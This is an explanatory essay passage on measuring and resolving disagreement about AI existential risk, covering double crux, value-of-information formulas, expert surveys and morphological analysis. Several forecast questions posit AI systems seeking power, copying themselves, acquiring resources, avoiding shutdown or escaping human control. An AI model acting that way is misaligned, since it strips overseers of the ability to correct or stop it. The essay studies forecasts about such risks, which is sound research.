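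The evidence that double crux works is thin. Sabien reports that the technique spread quickly within CFAR, which shows that the staff liked it. Sabien considered the concept fairly settled but the execution still in flux, and marked the version in CFAR's handbook "preliminary/tentative". A reader commenting on *Double crux* suspected that looking for cruxes helps little in itself, and that people benefit mainly from having a goal other than winning. A trial could test this by asking some pairs to look for cruxes and others to discuss the issue in good faith.

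Dan, a member of CFAR, described the core use of the technique more narrowly. He said it was for people who are trying to work out something they care about, when examining each other's thinking is among the more promising ways to do that. He advised against using it for disagreements in general. Public opponents in the AI debate often don't fit that description. The participants recruited by Rosenberg and colleagues came closer, since they held regular one-to-one calls to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, but the two groups' estimates barely converged.

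### Value of information

Double crux relies on people knowing what would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues instead calculated it from three probabilities that each participant supplied:

- *u*, the current probability of catastrophe;
- *c*, the probability that the crux event happens;
- *u₁*, the probability of catastrophe if the event happens.

The probability of catastrophe if the event does not happen, *u₀*, follows from the other three. A coherent person's two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely each case is, must average to the current estimate:

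u = c × u₁ + (1 − c) × u₀

The value of information (VOI) is how much learning the answer is expected to change one person's belief:

VOI = c × K(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × K(u₀, u)

K(p, q) = p log₁₀(p/q) + (1 − p) log₁₀((1 − p)/(1 − q))

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If forecasters are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, K(p, q) is the expected gain in score from forecasting p rather than q when p is correct.

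The largest possible VOI comes from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Dividing a question's VOI by that maximum gives a percentage, which makes it easier to compare people who start from very different estimates.

Rosenberg and colleagues use two hypothetical people, Elena and Farid, to illustrate how informative a participant's best question was. Elena puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and Farid puts it at 1%, and both think the crux event is 20% likely. Elena's estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Farid's would rise to 3.37% if it happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. The question has about 5% of the maximum value for Elena and 9.5% for Farid. At least half the participants in each group had a question roughly this good or better.

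The raw score and the percentage can rank the same changes differently. Rosenberg and colleagues preferred logarithms because they often consider a change from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 15% to 18%. However, the raw formula scores the change from 15% to 18% nearly nine times as high. Dividing by the maximum reverses the ranking, so that the change from 0.1% to 0.2% scores about six times as high.

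The averaging rule also limits what a confident person can expect to learn. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a man who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. If he is coherent, he can think there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that he will ever learn something that raises his estimate to 0.1%. A committed sceptic must therefore believe that alarming evidence is unlikely to appear or would not raise his estimate much, so a low VOI need not be a sign of stubbornness.

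Most participants seem to have considered what an event would reveal about the world in which it happened, so a high VOI does not mean that the event would cause or prevent a catastrophe. For example, a new safety law could reduce the danger and still raise someone's estimate of the risk, because governments might pass it only after AI had become frightening.

### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative to two people without doing anything for the disagreement between them. Suppose Elena and Farid agree on *c*, the probability of the crux event. Write *e* for Elena's estimate of catastrophe and *f* for Farid's, with the same subscripts as before. Both must obey the averaging rule:

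e = c × e₁ + (1 − c) × e₀

f = c × f₁ + (1 − c) × f₀

Subtracting one line from the other gives

e − f = c × (e₁ − f₁) + (1 − c) × (e₀ − f₀)

The left side is the present gap, and the right side is the average of the two possible future gaps. If Elena would remain the more worried of the two under either answer, the expected gap equals the present gap. If one answer would make Farid the more worried, the terms on the right have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the expected absolute gap is larger than the present one. The expected gap is never smaller than the present one, so two people who agree on how likely an event is cannot expect it to bring them closer together, however much each would learn from it.

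The result changes if they disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose Farid thinks it is 60% likely, and estimates the risk at 1.4% if it happens and 0.4% if it doesn't. Farid's overall estimate is still 1%.

| | Both say 20% | Elena says 20%, Farid 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Gap if the event happens | 2.8 points | 4.8 points |
| Gap if it does not | 29.3 points | 29.3 points |
| Average probability of the event | 20% | 40% |
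| Expected gap (now 24 points) | 24.0 points | 19.5 points |

The 19.5-point figure is the average of what Elena and Farid should each expect the gap to be. Elena should expect it to widen slightly, to 24.4 points, because she thinks the event probably won't happen and she would become more worried if it didn't. Farid should expect it to shrink to 14.6 points, because he thinks the event probably will happen and make Elena less worried.

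Rosenberg and colleagues measure the disagreement between two people as D(e, f) = K(e, f) + K(f, e). This is what Elena would gain in score by switching to Farid's view if he is right, plus what he would gain by switching to hers if she is right. The value of discrimination (VOD) is the present disagreement minus the expected one:

VOD = D(e, f) − [m × D(e₁, f₁) + (1 − m) × D(e₀, f₀)]

Here *m* combines the two people's probabilities for the event by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means they should expect to disagree less after learning the answer, and a negative one means they should expect to disagree more.

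With this measure too, VOD cannot be positive when both people give the event the same probability, because the divergence between two averages is never greater than the average of the divergences. For Elena and Farid, VOD is −0.11 when both say 20%.

When Farid says 60%, however, the two measures give different results. The geometric mean makes the event 38% likely, and the expected gap falls to 20.0 percentage points. But VOD is still slightly negative, at −0.015, because D depends on the ratio of the two people's odds as well as the distance between their probabilities. If the event does not happen, Elena's odds of catastrophe go from 33 times Farid's to about 105 times. Whether this question would reduce their disagreement depends on whether an analyst cares about points or ratios, so a study that uses VOD should also report the expected gap in points.

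A question has a high VOD when people disagree about how likely the event is but agree about what it would mean. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% if it didn't. Alice thinks such growth is 1% likely and Bob 44%, so learning the answer should remove 99.3% of their disagreement. Real pairs seldom have a question that would resolve so much. The best one the study found for 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant.

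### Looking for better questions

A low score may mean only that nobody has thought of the right question. McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviews could produce better questions. They spoke with 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, and offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events by 2030, each at least 10% likely, that would greatly raise that estimate. The interviewee picked the best event, described it in more detail and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. The interviewer repeated this for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070, with each new event building on the ones before. The resulting diagram is a conditional tree, a simple network of events in which each one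 changes the probability of what follows.

The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical of AI risk, rated each one in about a minute. The researchers used these ratings, and others from colleagues who knew the worried experts' views, to choose questions for a slower survey in which the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each. They ended up with ratings for 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

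| Question | Origin | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers try to shut down an AI that has sought power | Interviews | 1.59% |
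| AI developers solve the alignment of superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A computer wins a well-known bet on the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |
| AI buys things autonomously | Interviews | 0.02% |
| A language model succeeds at chess | Platforms | 0.00% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). One respondent accounts for much of the score of the question about voting and money. Without that question, the interview questions for 2030 still average about 0.8%, against roughly 0.1% for the platform questions.

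The comparison favours the interviews, though, because the researchers chose most of the 13 questions for doing well in the quick round, but chose the platform questions by how many people used them. As a check, they also included two interview questions drawn at random from the half that did badly in that round. These scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the popular questions. Much of the benefit may come from writing many questions and discarding most of them, which a platform could do without interviewing anyone.

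The filter also worked badly for the worried experts. Eleven of them each rated a random selection of questions from the list, so each question had only four to six ratings. The question about AI buying things, one of the two random picks, ranked second among their questions for 2030. Their ratings had little relation to the predictions of the colleagues who stood in for them.

The interviews brought up neglected subjects. Concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the topics in the interview questions but 7% of those in a larger set of platform questions. Only two of 31 interview suggestions about alignment had a close equivalent on the platforms.

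Another drawback of scoring everyone on the same list of questions is that each person may naturally divide the problem differently. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing another person's whole set of questions, filling in one's own probabilities and seeing what result they give. This could show that two people disagree about which questions matter, a disagreement that a common list would hide.

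### Predicted and actual changes of mind

All these scores depend on what people say they would believe. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking in 2030 whether forecasters revise their estimates as they expected to. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel provided some earlier evidence when he announced a large change of mind on 13 November 2026.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. One reason is a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because AI helped with the research. Another is AI's progress in mathematics.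 In 2024 it struggled with high-school competition problems, and it has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in the field, in 88 hours.

Patel changed his forecast because he thought that AI research, like mathematics, offers many results that a computer can check, so AI could automate the research first and acquire its missing abilities afterwards. People who had followed him might have predicted a different crux, since he says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he had spent a year and a half arguing that AI models are held back by their poor ability to learn. He still holds that view, and still thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything.

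He held part of this view before his forecast changed. In June he had introduced an interview about mathematics, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026), with the idea that mathematics shows concretely what AI progress in other fields will look like. If he already believed that, faster progress in mathematics should have shortened his timelines, and it did. But this is one person's account, given afterward. Without a conditional forecast written down beforehand, we can't tell whether his timelines shortened as much as he would have predicted.

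The participants in the 2023 study did write theirs down. One of their questions was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or a Millennium Prize problem. The median worried participant thought this 10% likely and the median sceptic 20%. It has now happened, more than three years before the deadline. By the participants' figures, though, it should hardly matter, because the question had 0.29% of the maximum VOI for the median worried participant and none for the median sceptic.

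Patel's reaction does not prove them wrong, because he was estimating when superintelligence will arrive, while they were estimating whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Both groups already thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by then, so an earlier date may not have changed their estimates much. Asking the same 22 people again now would test whether they were right about themselves.

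Two weeks after his announcement, Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the most worried of the reviewers in the table of responses to Carlsmith. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) found that they agreed much more than he had expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance that AI research done by AI would, before 2029, produce systems more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at above 50%.

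Erdil traced the difference to one causal question. If the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed, can AI keep improving its own ability to do AI research for long enough to make perhaps ten years of progress in six months? He thought the evidence was too weak to be confident that it can, even after the year's results in mathematics, and his median date for full automation was 2040. An earlier interview with him was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, so he may have changed his forecast too, though the title is weak evidence of what he predicted then.

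This question probably has a high value of discrimination, because Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about the answer and will eventually learn it. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. If that doesn't happen, his estimate should fall more than Erdil's.

It seems to matter less for what they would do. Both thought that a 20% chance was already enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be needed. Even if they agreed on every date, they could still disagree about another of their cruxes, which is how well AI systems much more powerful than humans would treat humans.

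## Inconsistency within one person and within a group

Calculating how much a question matters to someone only makes sense if their answers are consistent. Answers can be inconsistent in several ways, not all of which are mistakes.

| Type of clash | Example | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | "People can shut down any AI system" and "nobody could shut down this one" | At least one statement |
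| Incoherent probabilities | A 30% chance of an event by 2033 and a 20% chance by 2043 | At least one number |
| Answers that shift with wording | 17 years or 34 years, depending on how somebody asks for the same date | Nothing in either answer alone, but the person may have no settled view |
| Tension between a belief and a policy | A 5% chance of extinction and a wish for faster AI progress | Perhaps nothing |

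The last type is common among AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 58% gave at least a 5% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. Yet 65% said the current speed of AI progress, or a faster one, would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two percentages add up to 123%, so at least 23% of researchers probably hold both views.

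Their two views may be consistent. Most respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and someone who expects AI to cure diseases might accept a 5% risk to get the cures sooner. The views conflict only if the person also holds the causal belief that slowing down would reduce the risk and the value judgment that the reduction would be worth the delay.

### Testing one person's probabilities

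The law of total probability, the averaging rule used to calculate the value of information, can also test whether a person's answers are consistent. The overall risk estimate *u*, the chance *c* of an event, and the risk u₁ if the event happens together determine u₀, the risk if it does not. Because u₀ must be between 0 and 1, *u* must lie between c × u₁ and c × u₁ + (1 − c).

In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, a sceptic given the alias Kim put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.02%. Kim gave a 0.1% chance that by 2030 the evaluator METR or a similar group would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If that happened, Kim's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 5%. These answers are coherent, because 0.1% multiplied by 5% is 0.005%, which is less than 0.02%. They imply an estimate of about 0.015% if no group finds such an AI by 2030.

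If Kim had given the event a 1% chance, as the median sceptic did, and kept the other two answers, the event would contribute 0.05% to the risk. That is more than Kim's whole estimate, so u₀ would have to be about −0.03%, which is impossible for a probability. At least one of the three answers must then be wrong, but the test can't identify which. Kim could fix the inconsistency by raising the overall estimate to 0.05%, lowering the chance of the event to 0.4%, or lowering the 5% to 2%.

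Rosenberg and colleagues checked 647 sets of answers in this way and asked people to revise any that failed. The researchers eventually dropped 13 sets (2%). Six were incoherent, and the other seven implied that u₀ was exactly 0% or 100%, which is possible, but the researchers took it to be a mistake.

This test is lenient, because participants pass if any possible value of u₀ would make their other answers fit. A person picking all three numbers at random between 0% and 100% would pass half the time. The low failure rate is good evidence that the participants weren't guessing, but weaker evidence that their answers reflected a single worked-out view. Asking for u₀ as well would make the test much stricter, since the four numbers would have to satisfy the averaging rule exactly.

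In the larger survey, 196 respondents (7%) gave probabilities that fell as the deadline moved later, like the 30% and 20% in the table. An event that happens by 2033 has also happened by 2043, so Grace and colleagues removed these answers as errors. Seven of these respondents gave sets of answers that added up to 100%, so they may have thought they were being asked which period the event would fall in.

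### Two dates for nearly the same event

The best-known inconsistency in AI forecasts comes from two questions in a survey that the research group AI Impacts has run several times. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked the same about every *occupation*. Both told respondents to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself, and to consider whether automation was feasible rather than whether anyone would adopt it.

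An occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, or only slightly later. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reached 50%:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
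| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the tasks question and 774 answered the occupations question. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a difference this large is very unlikely to come from differences between the groups. The difference also appears in the answers before any curve-fitting. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task within 40 years. The median answer to the occupations question was 10%, even though that question allowed 50 years.

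Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last that machines could do.
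- Respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work.
- They may have answered the question about occupations by estimating when employers would actually adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

The assumption about disruption can't easily explain so large a gap by itself. If it were the only difference between the questions, a fall from 50% to 10% would require at least an 80% chance of major disruption. The explanation about physical work also has a problem. The jobs people named as among the last to be automated were most often in computing and mathematics, followed by science. Naming a difficult job seems a more promising explanation. Full automation has to wait for the hardest occupation, which respondents had just been asked to think of, while the other group wasn't asked to name the hardest task.

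A second comparison in the survey is harder to explain in these ways. Half the respondents gave the number of years until an event would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The others gave its probability within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats describe the same forecast, but for machines able to do every task, respondents who gave years put the 50% point at 17 years, while those who gave probabilities put it at 34.

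In the journal version of the study (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), respondents also said how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the survey's 24 years for every task than to its 93 years for every occupation. This doesn't establish which date is right. Respondents to the same survey gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. About three years later AI had solved one of those, which was among Patel's reasons for changing his forecast.

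Adamczewski combined the two questions with equal weight and used medians, which moved the 50% date to 2073. He argued that publishing two dates lets readers choose the one they prefer. He found seven papers that cited either result, of which six gave only the date for tasks and none gave only the date for occupations. A single date removes that choice, but it also hides the instability in the answers. Adamczewski acknowledged that a purist might call expert opinion on the question "undefined or unstable".

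AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results as coming soon.

### The wording of questions about extinction

The survey's estimates of extinction risk vary less. Respondents each saw one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate for this outcome was 5% from future AI advances in general, 5% from advances within the next 100 years and 10% from humans being unable to control advanced AI.

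These answers are close but in the wrong order. A catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also one caused by AI advances, so the general question should not have the lower median. This reversal may be another case of unpacking, in which naming a particular cause makes an event seem more likely. AI Impacts infers from the narrower questions that the median for the general risk is at least 5%. By the same reasoning, it would be at least 10% based on the answers to the question about control.

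Estimates from people with less technical training can be far less stable. In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, some college graduates saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated existential risk from AI in the form "1 in X" rather than as a percentage. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered the ordinary question.

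AI Impacts doubts that anything similar happened in its survey. A researcher who meant 0.0001% but wanted to give a whole number would probably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. People who have thought more about the effects of advanced AI also tend to give higher estimates, although they may have done so because the subject worried them. A better test would be to show the lightning example to half of the respondents in a future survey.

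### How a consistent group can contradict itself

A group can give inconsistent answers even when each member is consistent. Suppose three experts agree that AI will cause a catastrophe only if it escapes human control and the escape proves catastrophic.

| | AI will escape control | An escape would be catastrophic | AI will cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugo | Yes | No | No |
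| Jonas | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each premise wins by two votes to one, but the conclusion that follows from them loses by the same margin. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that no voting rule can always avoid such results if it treats all members alike and decides every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

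The panel would warn of a catastrophe if it voted on the premises and deduced the conclusion from them, but not if it voted only on the conclusion. An official who received only the result could not tell that it depended on the voting procedure.

### Averaging probabilities

The same problem arises with probabilities. Suppose Kira gives each of two successive steps to catastrophe a 90% chance and Leo gives each a 10% chance, with both estimating the second step on the assumption that the first has happened. Kira's overall estimate is 81% and Leo's is 1%, which average to 41%. But averaging their answers to each question first gives 50% for each step, and multiplying those gives 25%.

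With two steps, the difference between the methods is exactly the covariance of the answers:

average of products = product of averages + covariance

Here the covariance is 0.16, because the person who gives a high answer to one question also gives a high answer to the other. If Kira had said 90% and 10%, and Leo 10% and 90%, the covariance would be −0.16. Both would put the overall risk at 9%, but averaging their answers to each question and then multiplying the averages would still give 25%.

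The 41% is usually the better summary for someone who doesn't know whether to trust Kira or Leo, because if the first step happened, that would be evidence for Kira's view. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of a sudden jump in AI capability. Combining the answers step by step makes more sense when people know about different things, for example if Kira is an expert on the first step and Leo on the second.

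Averaging can also make a group fail the test of total probability. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and how that would affect the risk of existential catastrophe. Two worried participants, under the aliases Vincent and Stella, gave these answers:

| | Chance of such growth | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Implied overall risk |
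|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | 35% | 60% | 13.9% | 30% |
| Stella | 52% | 1% | 19.8% | 10% |
| Average | 43.5% | 30.5% | 16.9% | 20% |

Vincent and Stella each give consistent answers, but the averages of their answers are inconsistent, because the first three imply an overall risk of 22.8%, not 20%. The averages also suggest that rapid growth would be moderately bad news, which neither Vincent nor Stella believes.

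The answers of a larger group can be combined in more ways. Not counting the extreme sceptic David Thorstad, eight of Carlsmith's reviewers gave a probability for every premise. The table below shows several ways of combining the products of each reviewer's probabilities, with and without Thorstad's. One method is the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies *n* people's odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability.

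| Method | Eight reviewers | With Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the reviewers' products | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Product of the average answers to each premise | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Median of the reviewers' products | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.2% | 1.3% |

The group estimate for all nine reviewers is 11.2% using the ordinary average and 1.3% using the geometric mean of odds. Including Thorstad barely changes the ordinary average but cuts the geometric mean by three-quarters. Adamczewski explains that the geometric mean responds strongly to extreme answers, which is desirable only if the analyst takes those answers at face value. Thorstad's estimate of about 0.00002% is the product of his answers for each premise, and it depends heavily on whether he really means 0.1% for one premise and 0.5% for another.

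### Froolow's analysis of AI risk

Froolow's essay *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022) used the spread of experts' answers for each of Carlsmith's premises instead of a single probability. A simulation repeatedly drew one answer for each premise and multiplied them, producing a distribution of possible risks. Most of the results were low and a few were very high, so the average was well above the typical result. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and that finding out whether we do would be especially valuable.

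The conclusion about research is stronger than the reassurance. Suppose nine out of ten equally likely worlds have a 1% risk of catastrophe and the tenth has a 60% risk. We would probably be in a low-risk world, but until we knew which world we were in, our chance of catastrophe would be the average, 6.9%. Someone deciding now how much to spend on safety should use that figure. Research that could show which world we are in would be very valuable.

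The simulation's result also depends on whether the computer draws each premise separately or keeps each reviewer's answers together. Drawing separately can combine Kokotajlo's view of alignment with Garfinkel's view of whether people would recover from a failure. The eight reviewers' answers allow 8⁶ = 262,144 such draws, of which only eight take every answer from the same person. The average risk over all of these draws is 7.8%, the same as when each premise is averaged first. Keeping each reviewer's answers together gives 12.6%.

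People who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about others, and drawing the answers separately removes that pattern. This discards useful information if the reviewers share a good reason for linking the premises, such as a belief that AI capability will jump suddenly. But it might correct a bias if one person's general pessimism has influenced all of their answers. Readers can't tell which explanation is right from the probabilities alone, but they might be able to from the reviewers' written reasons.

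A more basic problem is that a spread of opinions differs from a spread of possible worlds. Giving each of nine reviewers an equal chance of being drawn assumes that each is equally likely to be right. Inviting another sceptic would make low-risk worlds appear more common, though nothing about AI would have changed.

### Confused people or faulty questions

These inconsistencies have different causes. When answers conflict only after someone combines them, as with Gita, Hugo and Jonas, the conflict need not be the fault of the people or the questions. The analyst has to choose a way of combining the answers and should say how much the result depends on that choice.

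Vincent and Stella disagree partly because of the question's fine print, which excluded any output produced by AI outside human control. Stella relied on this, reasoning that such growth would mean people had learned to control powerful AI. Vincent treated growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would mean a higher risk, eight thought a lower one, and four thought it would make no difference. Some of that disagreement might disappear if everyone read the fine print the same way.

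The gap between tasks and occupations is harder to attribute entirely to careless wording. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people talk through their interpretations as they answered, and the gap has appeared in all three published surveys. The different instructions and the preceding questions may explain part of it. But the difference between 17 and 34 years appeared when only the form of the answer changed, which suggests that many AI researchers have no particular date in mind and come up with one when asked.

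That does not show that individual researchers contradict themselves, because no respondent answered both versions of either question. The best direct evidence about individuals comes from the project by Rosenberg and colleagues, where fewer than 1% of the sets of answers were still incoherent after participants had a chance to revise them. The participants were unusually practised and spent weeks on the subject, so they may not be typical of AI researchers.

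AI Impacts could settle much of this by asking the same respondents about both tasks and occupations, showing them any gap between their two dates, and letting them revise. If respondents explained the gap by pointing to physical work or slow adoption, the fault would lie in the questions. If they instead moved one date to match the other, their own views would have been inconsistent, and it would matter a good deal whether they moved towards 2047 or 2116.

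## Morphological analysis and unexamined combinations of views

Morphological analysis begins with every possible combination of answers, whereas a check for inconsistency begins with the answers people have given. The analyst removes the combinations whose parts conflict and compares the rest with the positions people hold, hoping to find a reasonable view that nobody has considered.

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. Álvarez and Ritchey (2015), in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, give examples from some 80 published articles, on subjects from engineering design to creative writing. Zwicky worked by hand and marked each pair of answers simply as possible or impossible. Tom Ritchey of the Swedish Morphological Society uses software that also records how strong each objection is and what kind of objection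 it is. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, sets out the modern procedure, which in outline has four steps:

1. Choose the component questions.
2. List the possible answers to each, leaving no gaps.
3. Take every pair of answers to different questions and judge whether both could hold. This step is the cross-consistency assessment.
4. Remove every configuration that contains an incompatible pair.

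Judging pairs takes much less work than judging every configuration. One of Ritchey's models, which covers how well Swedish rescue services are prepared for accidents with hazardous materials, has five questions that give 768 configurations but only 144 pairs. A model with 100,000 configurations needs no more than a few hundred judgments, because adding a question multiplies the number of configurations but adds far fewer pairs.

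Ritchey distinguishes three grounds for calling a pair incompatible:

- **Logical.** The answers contradict each other by their meaning. In a model of Sweden's bomb shelter programme, "only the largest cities" get priority contradicted "everyone gets the same shelter quality".
- **Empirical.** What we know of the world rules the pair out, at least for now. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, so a strategy of preventing the hazard doesn't go with that hazard.
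- **Normative.** The pair is possible but unwise or wrong. Fire chiefs objected to giving expensive specialised equipment to services without the training to use it.

Logical contradictions usually make up only a small share of the exclusions. Ritchey wants the grounds for exclusion kept separate so that nobody can present an ideological objection as evidence or an ethical one as logic. This is especially important when the configurations are people's views, because a normative exclusion removes a view because the analyst disapproves of it, and somebody may hold that view for reasons the analyst hasn't thought of.

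### A field of 108 configurations

Here is a small field for the dispute about AI risk.

| Component question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI match the top humans? | Within 10 years; in 10–50 years; later or never |
| How long will it then take to far surpass them? | Months; years; decades |
| Will AI systems behave as intended by default? | Yes; no |
| Will society correct failures in time? | Yes; no |
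| What policy is best? | Ordinary regulation; licensing; a halt |

The answers give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 108 configurations. An analyst has to judge 9 + 6 + 6 + 9 + 6 + 6 + 9 + 4 + 6 + 6 = 67 pairs of answers to different questions. Suppose the analyst excludes three pairs and accepts the other 64.

| Excluded pair | Ground | Configurations containing it | Configurations that return if the analyst allows it |
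|---|---|---|---|
| "Months" and "corrects failures in time" | Empirical | 18 | 14 |
| "As intended" and "halt" | Normative | 18 | 10 |
| "Later or never" and "halt" | Normative | 12 | 5 |

The exclusions overlap, so they remove 38 configurations rather than 48, leaving 70. Ten of the 70 include a halt, all with systems that misbehave (2 arrival dates × 5 combinations of speed and correction). The other 60 include one of the two milder policies (2 policies × 3 arrival dates × 2 kinds of behaviour × 5 combinations of speed and correction).

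None of the three exclusions is a logical contradiction, and each is open to challenge.

The argument against combining "months" with "corrects failures in time" is that governments and companies can't respond to a new danger that quickly. This argument is weaker if the systems behave as intended, because there may be few failures to correct. The implausible combination therefore has three parts: gains within months, systems that misbehave, and a society that still catches every serious failure. Excluding only that combination would leave 76 configurations instead of 70. Even that combination might be possible if society prepared its response in advance or used AI to speed it up.

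The analyst excluded the combination of "as intended" and "halt" because there seems to be no reason to stop building systems that do what people want. That assumes misbehaving AI is the only thing to worry about. In one scenario in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the UK's Government Office for Science published to help officials test policies, AI systems are generally safe but displace large proportions of cognitive workers by 2030, and most of the profits go overseas. Someone who expected that could reasonably want a halt, as could someone who fears what a dictator would do with obedient AI systems.

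The objection to pairing "later or never" with "halt" depends on whether the arrival date takes the policy into account. If it doesn't, halting AI now looks pointless because AI would arrive late anyway. If it does, the two answers fit together very well, because a successful halt is one of the most likely reasons for AI to arrive late. The analyst would have to reword the timing question as "When would AI match the top humans if nobody halted it?" Ritchey calls the cross-consistency assessment a "garbage detector" because it exposes vague concepts like this one, and he expects people to rewrite their questions after the first attempt.

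The table also wrongly requires everyone to say what happens after AI matches the top humans, including people who think it never will. Ritchey's remedy is to add an answer such as "not relevant".

### Placing people in the field

Several positions already described fit into this field, though only roughly, because each row reduces a person's probabilities and arguments to the answers they seem to favour. The superforecasters are the ones who answered Carlsmith's questions.

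| Position | Arrival | Speed of further gains | As intended | Corrected in time | Surviving configurations it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Within 10 years | Months or years | No | No | 6 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Open | Open | No | No | 24 |
| Superforecasters' median | Within 50 years | Open | No | Yes | 12 |
| Ege Erdil | 10–50 years | Years or decades | Open | Open | 20 |
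| Yann LeCun | Open | Years or decades | Open | Yes | 28 |

The table leaves the policy question open for everyone, because the estimates and interviews behind it are mostly about forecasts, so no one in it fits just one configuration. A published position is usually compatible with several configurations, and with more of them when the person has stated fewer opinions.

Together the five positions fit 56 of the 70 configurations. The other 14 all combine the same two answers, that AI systems behave as intended and that society fails to correct failures in time. Four more configurations with those answers fit Erdil's position, but only because his row leaves both questions open. None of the five positions includes an argument for this combination, so it is the obvious place to look for a neglected view.

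In one combination of views, AI matches the top humans within ten years and far surpasses them months later. It does what its owners intend, but they intend something terrible, and nobody corrects the resulting failures in time. The government's policy is to license AI. Making licences conditional on a system following instructions would not help, and might make the danger worse by limiting the number of owners. Somebody who took this combination seriously would care more about who may give AI orders than about whether it obeys.

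In another combination, AI arrives equally soon but takes decades to improve much further. It still behaves as intended, society still doesn't correct failures, and ordinary regulation applies. Critch and Tsimerman's example of solar panels replacing crops fits this combination, since each machine does its job and would pass any test of its behaviour. Regulators would therefore need to watch land use and food supplies as well as the machines.

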